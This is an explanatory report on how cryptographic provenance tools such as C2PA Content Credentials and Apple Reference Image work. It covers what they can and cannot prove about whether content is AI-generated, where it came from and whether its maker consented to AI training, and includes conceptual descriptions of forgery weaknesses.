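# Limits of cryptographic provenance for proving where AI content came from and whether training was consented to

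## What is a provenance record, and what would it have to prove?

Provenance is the history of a piece of content: who or what made it, when, and what people have done to it since. A provenance record is any stored statement about that history, or about what the maker permits others to do with the content. A signed manifest, for instance, is a set of cryptographically signed statements attached to a file. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself that a detector can read. A ledger entry is part of a public record, such as a blockchain, where nobody can change old entries unnoticed.

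Demand for such records has grown with generative AI. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of several of these tools, lists laws in the European Union, China and California that require companies to mark AI-generated material. More recently, people have also wanted to use the same tools to show whether a work's maker agreed to its use in training AI.

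The idea of cryptographic provenance predates the current concern about AI content. In *The trustworthy digital camera*, Friedman (1994) proposed signing photographs with the cryptography already used to authenticate e-mail. In *An Authenticated Camera*, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (1996) designed protocols to show that a specific camera took an image at a specific time and place. Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards body. Members of that initiative and of Project Origin, a news effort led by Microsoft and the BBC, then formed the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, according to its founding announcement (C2PA, 2021). Records made to the coalition's standard are publicly called Content Credentials.

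An invented case shows what people want from such records. Ana, a photographer, photographs a flooded street from a bridge. She signs the picture, marks it "no AI training" and publishes it on her website. A picture editor crops it. Someone reposts the cropped copy on a social network, where it appears without its record. A crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, copies it into a dataset. A company trains an image model on the dataset. Months later, a user asks the model for a picture of a flood and gets an image that looks a lot like Ana's street.

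### The tools

Most provenance methods rely on cryptographic hash functions. A hash function takes a file of almost any length and computes a short string of bits from it, called a hash. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, specifies a family of these functions, including SHA-256, which produces 256 bits whether the input is a text message or a film. It is computationally infeasible to work backwards from a hash to a file that produces it, or to find two different files with the same hash, and any change to a file will almost certainly change its hash. So if Ana keeps the hash of her picture, she can later tell whether a file is the same one, byte for byte. She can't tell how much a file has changed, because a recompressed copy that looks identical fails the comparison just as a copy with a body painted into the water does.

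Showing who computed a hash takes a digital signature, which depends on a pair of matched keys. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. The signer's software normally hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to compute the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can check the signature, and the check succeeds only if the file hasn't changed and the matching private key made the signature.

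A valid signature does not prove who the signer is. NIST points out that anyone holding a mathematically consistent key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature will verify. A certificate is meant to close this gap by pairing a public key with a named owner in a small file. The file is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that should first have seen proof of the owner's identity. C2PA (2025) defends its choice of this system by noting that web browsers use it to check websites. A validator, the software that checks a manifest, treats a signer as trusted only if the certificate leads back to an authority on its trust list. The link between key and name therefore depends on how carefully an organisation checks identity, however strong the cryptography is.

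The name on a provenance record may not be a person's. According to the explainer that C2PA publishes alongside its standard, the signing key belongs to the software or hardware that performed the operation, and the core standard leaves human identity to optional extensions. So "Ana signs the picture" usually means that her camera or editing program signs it for her.

Proving when a record was signed also requires a third party, because Ana's software can only copy the time from its own clock. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009) explains that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the accuracy of the time can be trusted. NIST (2025) has since withdrawn that guidance, but the point still holds. A trusted timestamp comes from a time-stamping authority. Under the *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams,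 Cain et al., 2001), the requester sends the authority a hash, and the authority adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The authority never sees the picture, and the protocol forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length or to name the requester in the timestamp.

A timestamp is evidence that data existed before the stated time, whether by a second or by ten years. Barker described a way to set both an earliest and a latest time for a signature. The signer gets a timestamp at time t₁ and includes it in what gets signed, then gets another at time t₂ covering the signed result. The signing must have happened after t₁, because the signed data includes the first timestamp, and before t₂, because the second timestamp covers the signature. This dates the signature but not the content, since Ana could sign a picture today that she took in 2019.

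Hashes and signatures fail when a file's bytes change, which happens constantly on the web because sites resize and recompress uploads. Watermarks and fingerprints tolerate some of these changes. As Young and colleagues explain, a watermark encoder makes slight changes to a picture or recording that people can't easily perceive, and a decoder can extract the hidden information even from an altered copy. Often that information is only an identifying number that leads to a fuller record kept elsewhere. A fingerprint adds nothing to the content. Software computes a compact description of the picture, designed to be the same for near-copies, and searches a database for a match. Because this method tolerates differences, two different pictures can match. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible fingerprint matches, and C2PA gives the same advice for records that software finds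 by fingerprint.

A ledger is an append-only list that the public can inspect, in which cryptography exposes any attempt to alter an old entry. C2PA's standard doesn't require a ledger, but it is compatible with blockchains, and some C2PA members have used them to store records.

### Five things to prove

To prove where a picture came from, a record would have to prove at least five things, which need different kinds of evidence.

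| What the record should prove | In Ana's case | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The content is unaltered | The file matches, byte for byte, the one that the software signed | A hash inside a signed record |
| Which key signed it | A particular private key made the signature | The signature, plus a certificate to get from key to name |
| When it was signed | The signature existed before Tuesday noon | A trusted timestamp |
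| The signed statements are true | A camera took this picture, on that bridge, on that day | Witnesses, other photographs, weather records, trust in the signer |
| Nothing relevant was left out | No undisclosed edit, no earlier sale of the rights | Inquiry |

Cryptography can help establish whether a record has been altered, which key signed it and when it existed, but only under certain conditions. According to NIST, the security of a signature system depends on keeping the private keys secret, and the algorithms in its 2023 standard are not expected to resist a large-scale quantum computer. The certificate authority also has to carry out its checks, and the time-stamping authority has to keep an accurate clock. These conditions are specific, and engineers can work on each of them.

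Truth and completeness are a different sort of problem because they depend on facts about the world that a signature check cannot verify. A signature check is a function V(K, M, S), where K is the public key, M the signed message and S the signature, and its output is either "accept" or "reject". Suppose M contains the statement "taken on 4 May". The function gets the same K, M and S whether Ana took the picture on 4 May or on 4 March, so it must give the same answer. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the inputs don't include the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

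Similarly, the check fails if someone deletes a sentence from M after signing, but it passes if the sentence was never in M.

C2PA's explainer says validation tests whether the provenance information is well-formed, untampered and signed by someone associated with a known trust list, not whether it is "true". Young and colleagues write that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. C2PA also concedes that provenance is not always complete, and gives an example close to Ana's. Somebody crops an image with a tool that doesn't update the record, then opens it in a tool that does. According to C2PA, the signer of the new record "implicitly attests to the crop action", even though the record doesn't mention the crop.

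Engineers can make some statements much harder to falsify, for instance by locking the signing key inside a camera's hardware so that the device, not its owner, supplies the time and settings. Young and colleagues consider this essential for trusting records made by cameras. This protection helps, but it moves the trust from Ana to the camera's manufacturer, and the record still cannot prove that the flood happened.

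### What a newspaper, a court and Ana would ask

A newspaper that finds the reposted copy, which has lost its record, would start with the five standard checks in First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a guide for journalists: whether this is the original, who captured it, when, where and why. An intact record could help a lot in establishing whether this is the original. It would also offer signed statements about who, when and where, which are only as reliable as the signer, but little about why.

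The newspaper also has to ask whether the picture shows what the caption claims, which is separate from whether the picture is real. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report on news and AI, calls the first question verification and the second authentication. Its example is a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Establishing that the photograph was genuine took work, but it didn't settle whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile. Reporters at The New York Times asked experts about that. Ana's picture could also be genuine but show a burst water main instead of what the caption claims.

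A court would first decide whether to admit the picture as evidence. US Federal Rule of Evidence 901, which Schellmann and colleagues cite, requires the side offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that side says it is. A valid signature helps with this because, according to NIST, a recipient can use one to show a third party that the claimed signer really made it. The other side's lawyer would then ask who had access to the signing key when the file was signed, and what the file looked like before that. Admitting the picture wouldn't establish that its contents are true. If Ana were suing the AI company, the court would also need to know whether her picture was in the dataset, whether the notice was attached to the copy that the crawler took, and whether she owned the rights to the picture.

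Ana saw the flood herself, so few of her questions are about it. She wants to know where her picture went, whether her name and notice went with it, and which companies copied it. She also wants to know whether a model learned from it, whether anyone read the notice and went ahead anyway, and whether the imitation is of her picture or of many similar ones. Her record is a statement made when she published the picture, and nearly everything she wants to know happened later, on other people's computers.

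### Origin and consent

Consent to training is separate from origin. Suppose Ana's record were perfect in all five respects: unaltered, signed with a known key, reliably dated, true in every statement about how she made the picture, and with no step of its history missing. A company reading it would know exactly where the picture came from, but not whether it may train on it. At most, it would know whom to ask. Consent can also exist without provenance. Ana might sell the company a training licence by ordinary contract and send the file with no record.

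Journalists already treat verification and permission as separate tasks. Under the Global Investigative Journalism Network's checklist, reporters verify the source, place and date of material posted by the public, and separately get the author's permission to use it. The two have been easier to confuse in provenance technology, perhaps because one tool seemed to serve both purposes from the start. Friedman recommended signatures both for authenticating photographs and for helping photographers enforce their copyright.

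A manifest can include a statement about training. C2PA's explainer mentions, among the statements that others may add, whether creators "wish to allow its use for AI training". Ana's "no AI training" can therefore be part of the signed record, with the same protection as everything else in it. Cryptography can then show that a particular key signed the notice and that nobody has edited it since. It can't show whether Ana was entitled to give or refuse permission. Perhaps she took the picture on assignment and an agency holds the rights. It also can't show whether the crawler ever encountered the notice. In this story it didn't, because the copy it took had already lost its record.

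A signed record that allows AI training deserves more suspicion than one that forbids it. A stranger could take the stripped copy from the social network and attach a new record that allows training, signed with a properly certified key. The record would pass every check, since the hash would match the file, the key would trace back to an authority on the trust list, and the timestamp would be accurate. If Ana had kept her own timestamped version, she could show that it existed earlier, which would be strong evidence in a dispute with the stranger. It wouldn't prove that she took the picture, and the company that relied on the stranger's record would have had no reason to look for her version.

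## What does a valid C2PA signature establish?

A stranger can attach a valid record to Ana's picture because a validator only checks whether the record matches the file, is internally consistent and fits a list of certificate authorities. What these checks establish depends on how software builds the record.

The rules are in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. Version 2.3 appeared in December 2025, and version 2.4 is now current. *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a C2PA white paper on version 2.4 that focuses on AI, describes the same basic structure.

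### How a camera builds Ana's manifest

Suppose Ana's camera supports C2PA. When she presses the shutter, the camera's software writes a set of assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One assertion lists actions, in this case only `c2pa.created`, with the time, the software's name and a code for "captured by a camera". Other assertions might contain the lens, the GPS position or a thumbnail.

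Every standard C2PA manifest must have exactly one hard binding, an assertion that contains a hash of the file. The manifest normally goes inside the file it describes (before the image data in a JPEG), so a hash of the whole file would have to include itself. C2PA avoids this with an exclusion range, a stretch of bytes that the hash skips. The camera reserves a gap for the manifest, hashes everything else, then writes the finished manifest into the gap without changing the gap's size.

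Anything inside an exclusion range can change without affecting the hash. The specification therefore recommends a single range, which makes it harder to insert data, and holds the signing software responsible for ensuring that changes there can't alter how other programs interpret the file. Since version 2.2, software using the simplest kind of hash may also exclude a file's ordinary metadata, such as the date and location a camera writes. C2PA recommends hashing that metadata where possible. If Ana's camera leaves it out of the hash, someone can change the GPS position from the river to another town, and the hash will still match. The validator will report the extra exclusion, but only as information, and the file will still pass.

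Next, the camera writes the claim, which gathers the assertions together. The claim names the software that built it and lists the location and hash of each assertion. It has two lists. "Created" assertions are the signer's own statements. "Gathered" assertions come from elsewhere, and C2PA gives the example of information that a person typed in. The signature protects both lists from alteration, but C2PA doesn't attribute gathered assertions to the signer. If Ana typed "no AI training" into a menu, the notice belongs in the gathered list, so the camera's maker doesn't vouch for it. (C2PA dropped its own training assertion in version 2.0, in January 2024, and the Creator Assertions Working Group, which writes extensions to the standard, has taken up that job.)

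The camera then signs the claim. Call the hashed bytes of the file P, the assertions A₁ to Aₙ, the claim C and the camera's private key k. If A₁ is the hard binding, then:

- A₁ contains H(P)
- C contains H(A₁), H(A₂), …, H(Aₙ)
- the signature is S = Sign(k, C)

If someone changes a pixel, H(P) no longer matches the value in A₁. If they update A₁ to match, its hash no longer matches the one in C. If they update C as well, the signature fails, and they can't make a new one without k. But they can discard the manifest and sign a new one with a different key, which is what the stranger did.

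After signing, the camera can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority and store the reply in the manifest. The specification recommends this but doesn't require it. A manifest without a trusted timestamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. Neither the time in the `c2pa.created` action nor the optional "claimed time of signing" field counts as a trusted timestamp.

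### What happens when someone edits the picture

When the picture editor crops Ana's photograph in software that supports the standard, the software writes a new manifest. The new manifest's list of actions begins with `c2pa.opened` instead of `c2pa.created`, and a reference identifies Ana's file as an "ingredient", C2PA's word for an existing file used to make a new one. The software copies Ana's manifest into the cropped file alongside the new one, hashes the cropped picture and signs with its own key. C2PA calls the newest manifest the active manifest.

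Ingredients have different relationships to the finished file. Ana's photograph is the "parent" of the crop. A picture pasted into a collage is a "component". Material given to an AI model, such as a prompt or reference picture, is an "input".

The editing software may also remove some of Ana's assertions, for instance to hide where she was standing. It must record which ones it removed, and it must not remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

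Once Ana's manifest is inside the cropped file, a validator can still check its signature but can't compare its hash with her original picture, because the original bytes are no longer there. The specification therefore only calls for hard-binding checks on the active manifest. The cropping software has to validate Ana's file when it opens it and write the result into the new manifest. A newspaper that finds Ana's manifest inside the cropped file is therefore relying on the cropping software for the connection between the two.

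### Who signs, and who decides which signers to trust

Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, the software or device that builds a claim must also sign it, so a camera signs on the photographer's behalf. Version 2.0 also removed the fields that identified people, so a newspaper that opens a photo's manifest may not find the photographer's name.

C2PA maintains its own trust list of authorities that issue signing certificates for hardware and software. Ana's camera includes the chain of certificates that links it to one of them. Entries on the list can have start and end dates, so C2PA can stop accepting new signatures under an authority without invalidating properly timestamped older ones. Time-stamping authorities have a separate list.

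A validator must use C2PA's list of trusted authorities for certificates issued specifically for signing C2PA claims, but the specification encourages developers to let users add other authorities. Developers may also let users keep a private "address book" of individual certificates, which must be empty when the software is installed. Two validators that follow the specification can therefore give different results for the same file. If a newspaper has added a freelancer's certificate to its address book, the freelancer's pictures will show as trusted there but as untrusted for a reader with default settings.

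### What each check rules out

The specification doesn't fix a strict order for validation, but a validator can go through the checks like this:

1. **Find the manifest.** The validator looks inside the file. If there's nothing there, it can follow a link in the file's metadata or in the web server's response, or look for a file of the same name ending in `.c2pa`. If a picture contains two separate sets of manifests, the validator treats it as having none. This prevents someone from adding a rival set and leaving the software to choose.
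2. **Read the claim.** There must be exactly one claim in the manifest, with its required fields. This rules out a damaged or ambiguous record.
3. **Check the timestamp.** If there's a timestamp, it has to cover this signature and come from an authority the validator accepts. The validator then uses that time to decide whether the signer's certificate was in date. This rules out a signature made after the certificate expired. A defective timestamp doesn't fail the manifest. The validator ignores it and uses today's date instead.
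4. **Check the certificate.** The chain has to lead to an accepted authority. This rules out a signer with a home-made certificate. The validator also tries to find out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, although it may skip the online query.
5. **Check the signature.** This rules out any change to the claim since the signer signed it.
6. **Check the assertions.** Each one has to match its hash in the claim. This rules out somebody rewriting a statement, deleting one without declaring it or slipping in an extra one. The validator also confirms that there is one hard binding, no more than one parent, and a `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened` action.
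7. **Check the ingredients.** The earlier manifests have to match the hashes that the newer manifest recorded. This rules out swapping Ana's manifest for someone else's inside the cropped file. An ingredient that never had a manifest passes, with a note that its provenance is unknown.
8. **Check the hard binding.** The validator hashes the file again, skipping the exclusion ranges. This rules out changes to any of the bytes that the signer hashed.

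C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes "Valid" results from "Trusted" ones. A Valid result means that nobody has tampered with the record or the content, but the signer may not be on C2PA's trust list. A Trusted result also means that the signer is on the list. Anyone can make their own certificate, enter the name of a famous camera in the field for the signing software and produce a Valid record. Only a Trusted result connects the record to a product that a listed authority has checked.

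For Ana's original file, "Trusted" means that a product with a certificate from a listed authority signed this claim, and that neither the signed statements nor the hashed bytes have changed since. If there's a trusted timestamp, the signature also existed by that time.

Under C2PA's guiding principles, the standard should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". Its trust model covers only the signer's identity, which readers can use, along with other clues, to decide for themselves whether to trust the assertions.

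### What the conformance programme adds

C2PA's conformance programme is supposed to keep certificates from programs that would sign whatever their users asked them to. Without that restriction, a place on the trust list wouldn't mean much. The programme opened on 4 June 2025 and covers products that create manifests, products that validate them, and certificate authorities.

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a company applies by signing a legal agreement and submitting documents about its product. If the product creates manifests, the documents must explain how it generates its keys, stores them and protects them from misuse. C2PA puts successful products on a public list, and certificate authorities on the trust list can then issue certificates for them.

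The programme has two assurance levels. The signing certificate includes the level, so a validator can read it from the file. A product's design sets its maximum level, but an individual phone or camera may get a lower one. Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware protection, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from SSL.com, which sells signing services. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* announced.

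The Content Authenticity Initiative says a higher assurance level means more confidence that the claims a product signs "reflect its intended behavior". It makes it harder for someone to extract the key or trick the software into signing a forged claim. But the level is a judgment about the product, not about any particular picture, and a phone that photographs a printed photograph is still behaving as its makers intended.

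The programme is also still small. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, according to C2PA, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest and faced a queue. Companies outside the programme can still say that their products follow the standard, and C2PA advises buyers to ask them for a demonstration. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

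### What a signer has to declare about AI

The main label for AI content is the `digitalSourceType` field. Its values come from a list maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a model generated all of the content. Separate values cover photographs altered with a generative model and composites with at least one AI-made element.

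Two short manifests show how much depends on this field. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street. The generator signs the result with this manifest, simplified here:

```
signer: Example Image Generator
actions:
  c2pa.created
    when: 2026-05-04T09:12:00Z
    softwareAgent: Example Image Generator 3.0
    digitalSourceType: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
hard binding: hash of flood.png
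```

The user then takes a screenshot, which leaves the manifest behind, and crops it in a photo editor that supports the standard. The editor signs this one:

```
signer: Example Photo Editor
actions:
  c2pa.opened
    ingredient: screenshot.png (parent, no manifest)
  c2pa.cropped
    when: 2026-05-04T09:40:00Z
    softwareAgent: Example Photo Editor 2.1
hard binding: hash of flood-final.jpg
```

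Both manifests validate, and both are Trusted if the two products have certificates from listed authorities. The second manifest doesn't mention AI, although a model generated every part of the street. Nobody cheated at signing. The editor could not determine where the screenshot came from, and it accurately recorded opening and cropping a file. The only hint is the validator's note that the ingredient's provenance is unknown, and a scanned family photograph would get the same note.

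The rules are stricter when the signing software uses AI. C2PA's implementation guidance says that software creating new content needs to provide a source type. According to C2PA's white paper, a newly generated AI file needs at least the `c2pa.created` action with a time, the name of the AI tool and one of the AI source types. When software uses AI to change an existing file, the source type must appear on at least one of the later actions or ingredients. The white paper is presented as guidance, with the specification taking precedence, and its wording is looser for an ingredient without a manifest. If such a file is known to be AI-made, the software "may still wish to label the ingredient as generative".

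An image generator that leaves out the source type when it creates a picture therefore breaks C2PA's rules. A dishonest company could more easily have its generator enter the code for a camera capture. The field would then be present and correctly formed, and the validator would have nothing to compare it with. The conformance programme gives C2PA some leverage over such a company, which would have signed a legal agreement, but someone would first have to discover the false entry.

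Much of the rest is up to the signer:

| Subject | What the rules require | What they leave to the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Having a manifest | Nothing, since the standard is opt-in | Whether to attach one at all |
| The file | Exactly one hard binding | Whether the hash covers ordinary metadata |
| The software | A name | Its version and operating system |
| The history | A "created" or "opened" action | Whether to state that the list of actions is complete |
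| AI origin | A source type when the software generates content or edits with AI | The truth of the value, and how to label files that arrive without a manifest |
| Details of AI use | Nothing | The model's name, the prompt, the degree of human oversight and the area that changed |
| Time of signing | Nothing from an outside authority | Whether to get a trusted timestamp |

Version 2.3 recommends that signers state whether their list of actions is complete. A signer who says the list is complete will find it harder to explain away a missing crop later, but readers still have to trust that statement. The same version allows actions in the gathered list, so a manifest can contain a record of AI editing that the signer doesn't vouch for.

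The optional details can be precise. A signer can record that AI replaced a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video, and mark the rectangle where the face appears. A newer AI disclosure assertion can record the model's type and name and describe human involvement, for example as "prompt_guided". The assertion is optional, but a signer who includes it must state the model type. Content Credentials are therefore good at helping honest companies describe what they did, but much less useful for finding AI content whose makers would rather not label it.

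### How C2PA compares with other metadata

Picture files contained some of this information long before C2PA. Cameras write Exif metadata, which includes the date, the exposure and sometimes the location. Photographers and news agencies add captions, credits and copyright notices in IPTC fields. Ordinary software can change both kinds of metadata without leaving a trace. An IPTC field can contain the same code that C2PA uses to mark an image as AI-generated, so the only difference is whether the code is signed.

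Plain metadata inside a signed file is not a signed statement. C2PA's specification uses GPS as its example. If the hard binding covers the Exif location, a validator can detect a later change to it, but the signer takes responsibility for its accuracy only by copying it into a created assertion.

JPEG Trust is an ISO standard from the committee behind the JPEG format. It builds on C2PA's manifest structure, and C2PA added compatibility with it in version 2.1. Its main addition is the trust profile, a set of conditions that a user can test a file against. A news agency's profile might require a camera source type and a timestamp, while an advertising agency's might allow labeled AI images. The result depends on the same signed statements, so a file with a false source type can still satisfy a profile.

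*Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group, adds an assertion to the C2PA manifest that can identify a person involved in making the file. The holder of a credential proves control of a digital identity and uses it to document their role, such as photographer or publisher.

| Record | What is signed | Who signs | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
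| IPTC or Exif metadata | Nothing | Nobody | What the last program or person to edit the fields wrote there |
| C2PA manifest | The claim, and through it the assertions and the file's hash | The product that made or edited the file | Which product signed, and whether the file and statements have changed since |
| Identity assertion | A link between an identity, the file and any other assertions the holder selects | A person or organisation | That whoever controls this identity chose to connect it with the file |
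| JPEG Trust | A manifest built on C2PA's structure | The holder of the signing certificate | Whether the signed record meets the user's chosen conditions |

An identity assertion would let Ana vouch for her notice about AI training. With only the camera's signature, the notice is text that someone entered and nobody vouches for. The Creator Assertions Working Group's design lets her bind her identity to the picture and to specific assertions, including the notice. A company reading the file would then know that the refusal came from whoever controls Ana's credential, and whom to contact.

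## Can a camera prove that a photograph shows a real scene?

In the flood example, a photo-editing program signed an accurate record of a fake street because it had no way to check where the screenshot came from. Any program that opens an existing file has this problem, but a camera creates the first file. If it signs the picture before anyone can alter it, there is no earlier history missing from the record. That makes signing at capture the strongest case for cryptographic provenance. Stanford's Starling Lab calls the result a "birth certificate" in *Authenticated Camera Capture*, a project whose partners include Reuters, Canon and Leica.

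How much that certificate proves depends on whether anyone could have changed the data between the sensor and the signature, and on what was in front of the lens. Engineers have made a lot of progress on protecting the data but much less on checking the scene.

### Raw data or finished picture

Each point on a camera sensor typically measures light through a single red, green or blue filter, and software then estimates the two missing colours, a step called demosaicing. The software also corrects the darkening that a lens causes towards the edges, adjusts the tones and compresses the file. The manufacturer has to decide whether the camera signs the image data before or after this processing.

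Signing the sensor's raw values leaves very little room for tampering. But a newspaper can't print raw values. Software has to turn them into a picture first, which changes the bytes, so the signature doesn't cover the picture the newspaper prints.

Signing the finished picture solves that problem but gives an attacker more chances to tamper with the image before signing. In its design paper for a feature called Apple Reference Image, Apple (2026) describes two attacks on cameras that sign late. An attacker can feed false pixel data into the connection between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that C2PA software on an insecure device will sign a fake video stream injected by a hardware attack, and rates that software's assurance as high for the manifest and zero for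 the content's origin.

Late signing also covers any changes the camera's own software made to the picture. Masud, Punnappurath and Zhao (2026) warn in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, a paper with Samsung co-authors, that cameras now use AI models that can invent detail at the moment of capture. This detail is usually harmless, such as sharper edges or extra texture, but AI zoom and low-light enhancement can change what a picture appears to show. In Ana's photograph, AI zoom might turn a blurred street sign into a legible but wrong one. They propose fitting a small neural network to each picture so that users can recover the version from before the AI step. This method does not address forgery.

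Labels can disclose some of the processing behind a photograph. Android Authority found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro marks pictures taken at 30x to 100x zoom as edited with AI tools, because that zoom uses generative AI. But pictures from Add Me, which combines shots so that the photographer can appear in a group photo, get the same tag as a picture that someone has only cropped or brightened.

### How Apple Reference Image works

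Apple announced Reference Image on 9 September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Its way around the choice between raw and finished is to sign twice: the sensor signs the raw data, then Apple's servers turn that data into a picture and Apple signs the result. Two other accounts add detail to Apple's paper. One is by Sam Gregory, who has worked on tools for trustworthy photography at the human rights organisation WITNESS: Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, draws partly on a briefing from Apple. The other is by Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, for the Swiss site macprime. Together they describe these steps:

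1. On the factory line, each sensor generates its own pair of keys, and it never releases the private one. Apple certifies the public key. A factory record links the sensor to the Secure Enclave, the security processor in the same phone.
2. The photographer turns the feature on in the phone's settings and selects Reference mode in the camera app. The sensor restarts into a special mode, in which it signs the pixel data immediately after capture and its firmware can't modify the data.
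3. The phone regularly collects signed time tokens from Apple, on average every 15 minutes. The sensor signs the latest token together with the pixels, so the capture must have happened after that token's time.
4. The Secure Enclave signs the few values that don't come from the sensor, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom.
5. After the capture, the phone requests another token, which sets the latest possible time.
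6. The phone stores all this as a "secure digital negative" beside the ordinary photo. It can stay there indefinitely, and the photographer can pass it on undeveloped.
7. If the photographer chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data they process. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. A neural network also scores whether the data has the physical characteristics of a real sensor's output.
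8. The servers demosaic the data, adjust the tones and compress the result into a JPEG, which Apple's signing service then signs. Every reference image has the same Apple signature.

The photographer ends up with an ordinary photo that anyone can edit and a reference image that nobody can edit without breaking the signature.

The time bounds use the method that Barker described, which on its own dates a signature but not the content. In Reference mode the sensor signs only what it has just captured, so dating the signature also dates the exposure. Suppose Ana's phone collects a token at 13:50, she takes the picture at 14:05, and the phone has no connection until 18:20. The record shows that she took it between 13:50 and 18:20. If the servers can't verify the earlier token, Apple sets the lower bound to 31 March 2026, a date before the feature existed, and the window could be months long.

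On the day of the launch, the software developer Michael Tsai wondered why the picture had to leave the phone (Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*). Apple's reason, given in its paper six days later, is that an attacker who has taken over the phone still can't interfere with processing on the servers. Using servers also keeps the fraud model out of attackers' hands. Apple doesn't disclose how that model works. Gregory considers this defensible because disclosure would help forgers.

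The final signature combines RSA-3072 with ML-DSA-87, an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, which addresses the weakness that NIST acknowledged in its 2023 standard. Apple can revoke a single photo, or every photo from one sensor, without revealing who took them. According to Gregory, Apple can revoke everything from a sensor if a series of its photos drifts far enough from what Apple's sensors should produce. So what looks to the reader like a yes-or-no answer depends on a statistical judgment. In principle, a false alarm could lead Apple to revoke a whole set of genuine photos.

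Gregory considers Apple's approach the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality, and praises Apple for not tying trust in a picture to the photographer's identity. Gregory supports the idea and has argued for more than a decade that cameras should have such features, but also helped write C2PA's guiding principles and has no obvious reason to favour a rival system.

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers have been more sceptical, objecting that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple answers that experts can examine the processing software and that a tamper-evident log lists every version its servers run. Requests for time tokens also pass through a system that hides the phone's internet address from the time service. These measures make it much harder for Apple to cheat unnoticed. But Apple still makes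 the phone, certifies the sensor's key, issues the time tokens, runs the checks, signs the picture and controls revocation. C2PA divides those jobs among camera makers, certificate authorities and time-stamping authorities.

By default, the phone moves a negative to the deleted photos once the servers have developed it, and erases it after 30 days unless the photographer restores it. This could weaken the film analogy. Anyone who might have to defend a picture in court should keep the negative, because without it an independent expert can't repeat the checks that Apple's servers made.

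Few photographers can use the system so far. It relies on a new sensor in the main camera, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026), and at launch worked on only two phones, the cheaper starting at $1,199. Rechsteiner wrote in September that only devices running iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27 can display a reference image. Apple has promised that other developers will offer viewing software.

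### Where other cameras keep their keys

Google's Pixel 10 signs its photos using the C2PA standard. According to *Pixel 10 fights AI fakes with new Android photo verification tech*, the phone generates and stores its signing keys in the Titan M2, a separate security chip. Before issuing a certificate, Google's certificate authorities check the phone's hardware and the app requesting it. Leica, Sony and Nikon also keep their cameras' private keys in secure hardware, according to Starling Lab, though Nikon had to withdraw its certificates in 2025 after a flaw was discovered.

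Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed that keeping the signing key in secure hardware isn't enough to prevent forgeries. Buchanan gained control of a Pixel's operating system and had the security chip sign an AI-generated picture, which then passed validation as an unedited photograph from Google's camera app. The key never left the chip, but the chip signs the data that the phone's software sends it and can't check whether that data came from the sensor. Apple avoids this problem by putting the key inside the sensor, where the operating system can't submit a file for signing.

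Two of Apple's other criticisms of existing systems don't fit the Pixel 10 well. Apple objects that these systems take the time from the device's ordinary operating system, but the Pixel has a separate secure clock. Apple also warns that C2PA can tie a picture to the public identity of a person or device, but the Pixel uses a new key for each photo, so the keys don't link one photo to another.

| | Apple Reference Image | Pixel 10 | Leica, Sony and Nikon |
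|---|---|---|---|
| Where the capture key is | Inside the image sensor | In a security chip | In secure hardware in the camera |
| What the capture key signs | Raw pixel data | A C2PA record of the finished picture | A C2PA record of the finished picture |
| What an attacker needs to get a fake signed | Control of the sensor, or a convincing fake scene | Control of the phone's software, or a convincing fake scene | Control of the data before signing, or a convincing fake scene |
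| Who can check the result | People with recent Apple devices, as of September 2026 | Anyone with a C2PA validator | Anyone with a C2PA validator |

### Photographing a screen

A convincing fake scene can be very cheap to make. In a method called recapture, someone generates a picture of a flooded street, displays it on a good monitor in a dark room and photographs the monitor in Reference mode. The sensor signs a record of the light that reached it, the time bounds are accurate, and the phone's software hasn't been tampered with. The result is a real photograph taken by an iPhone sensor, but the flood it shows never happened.

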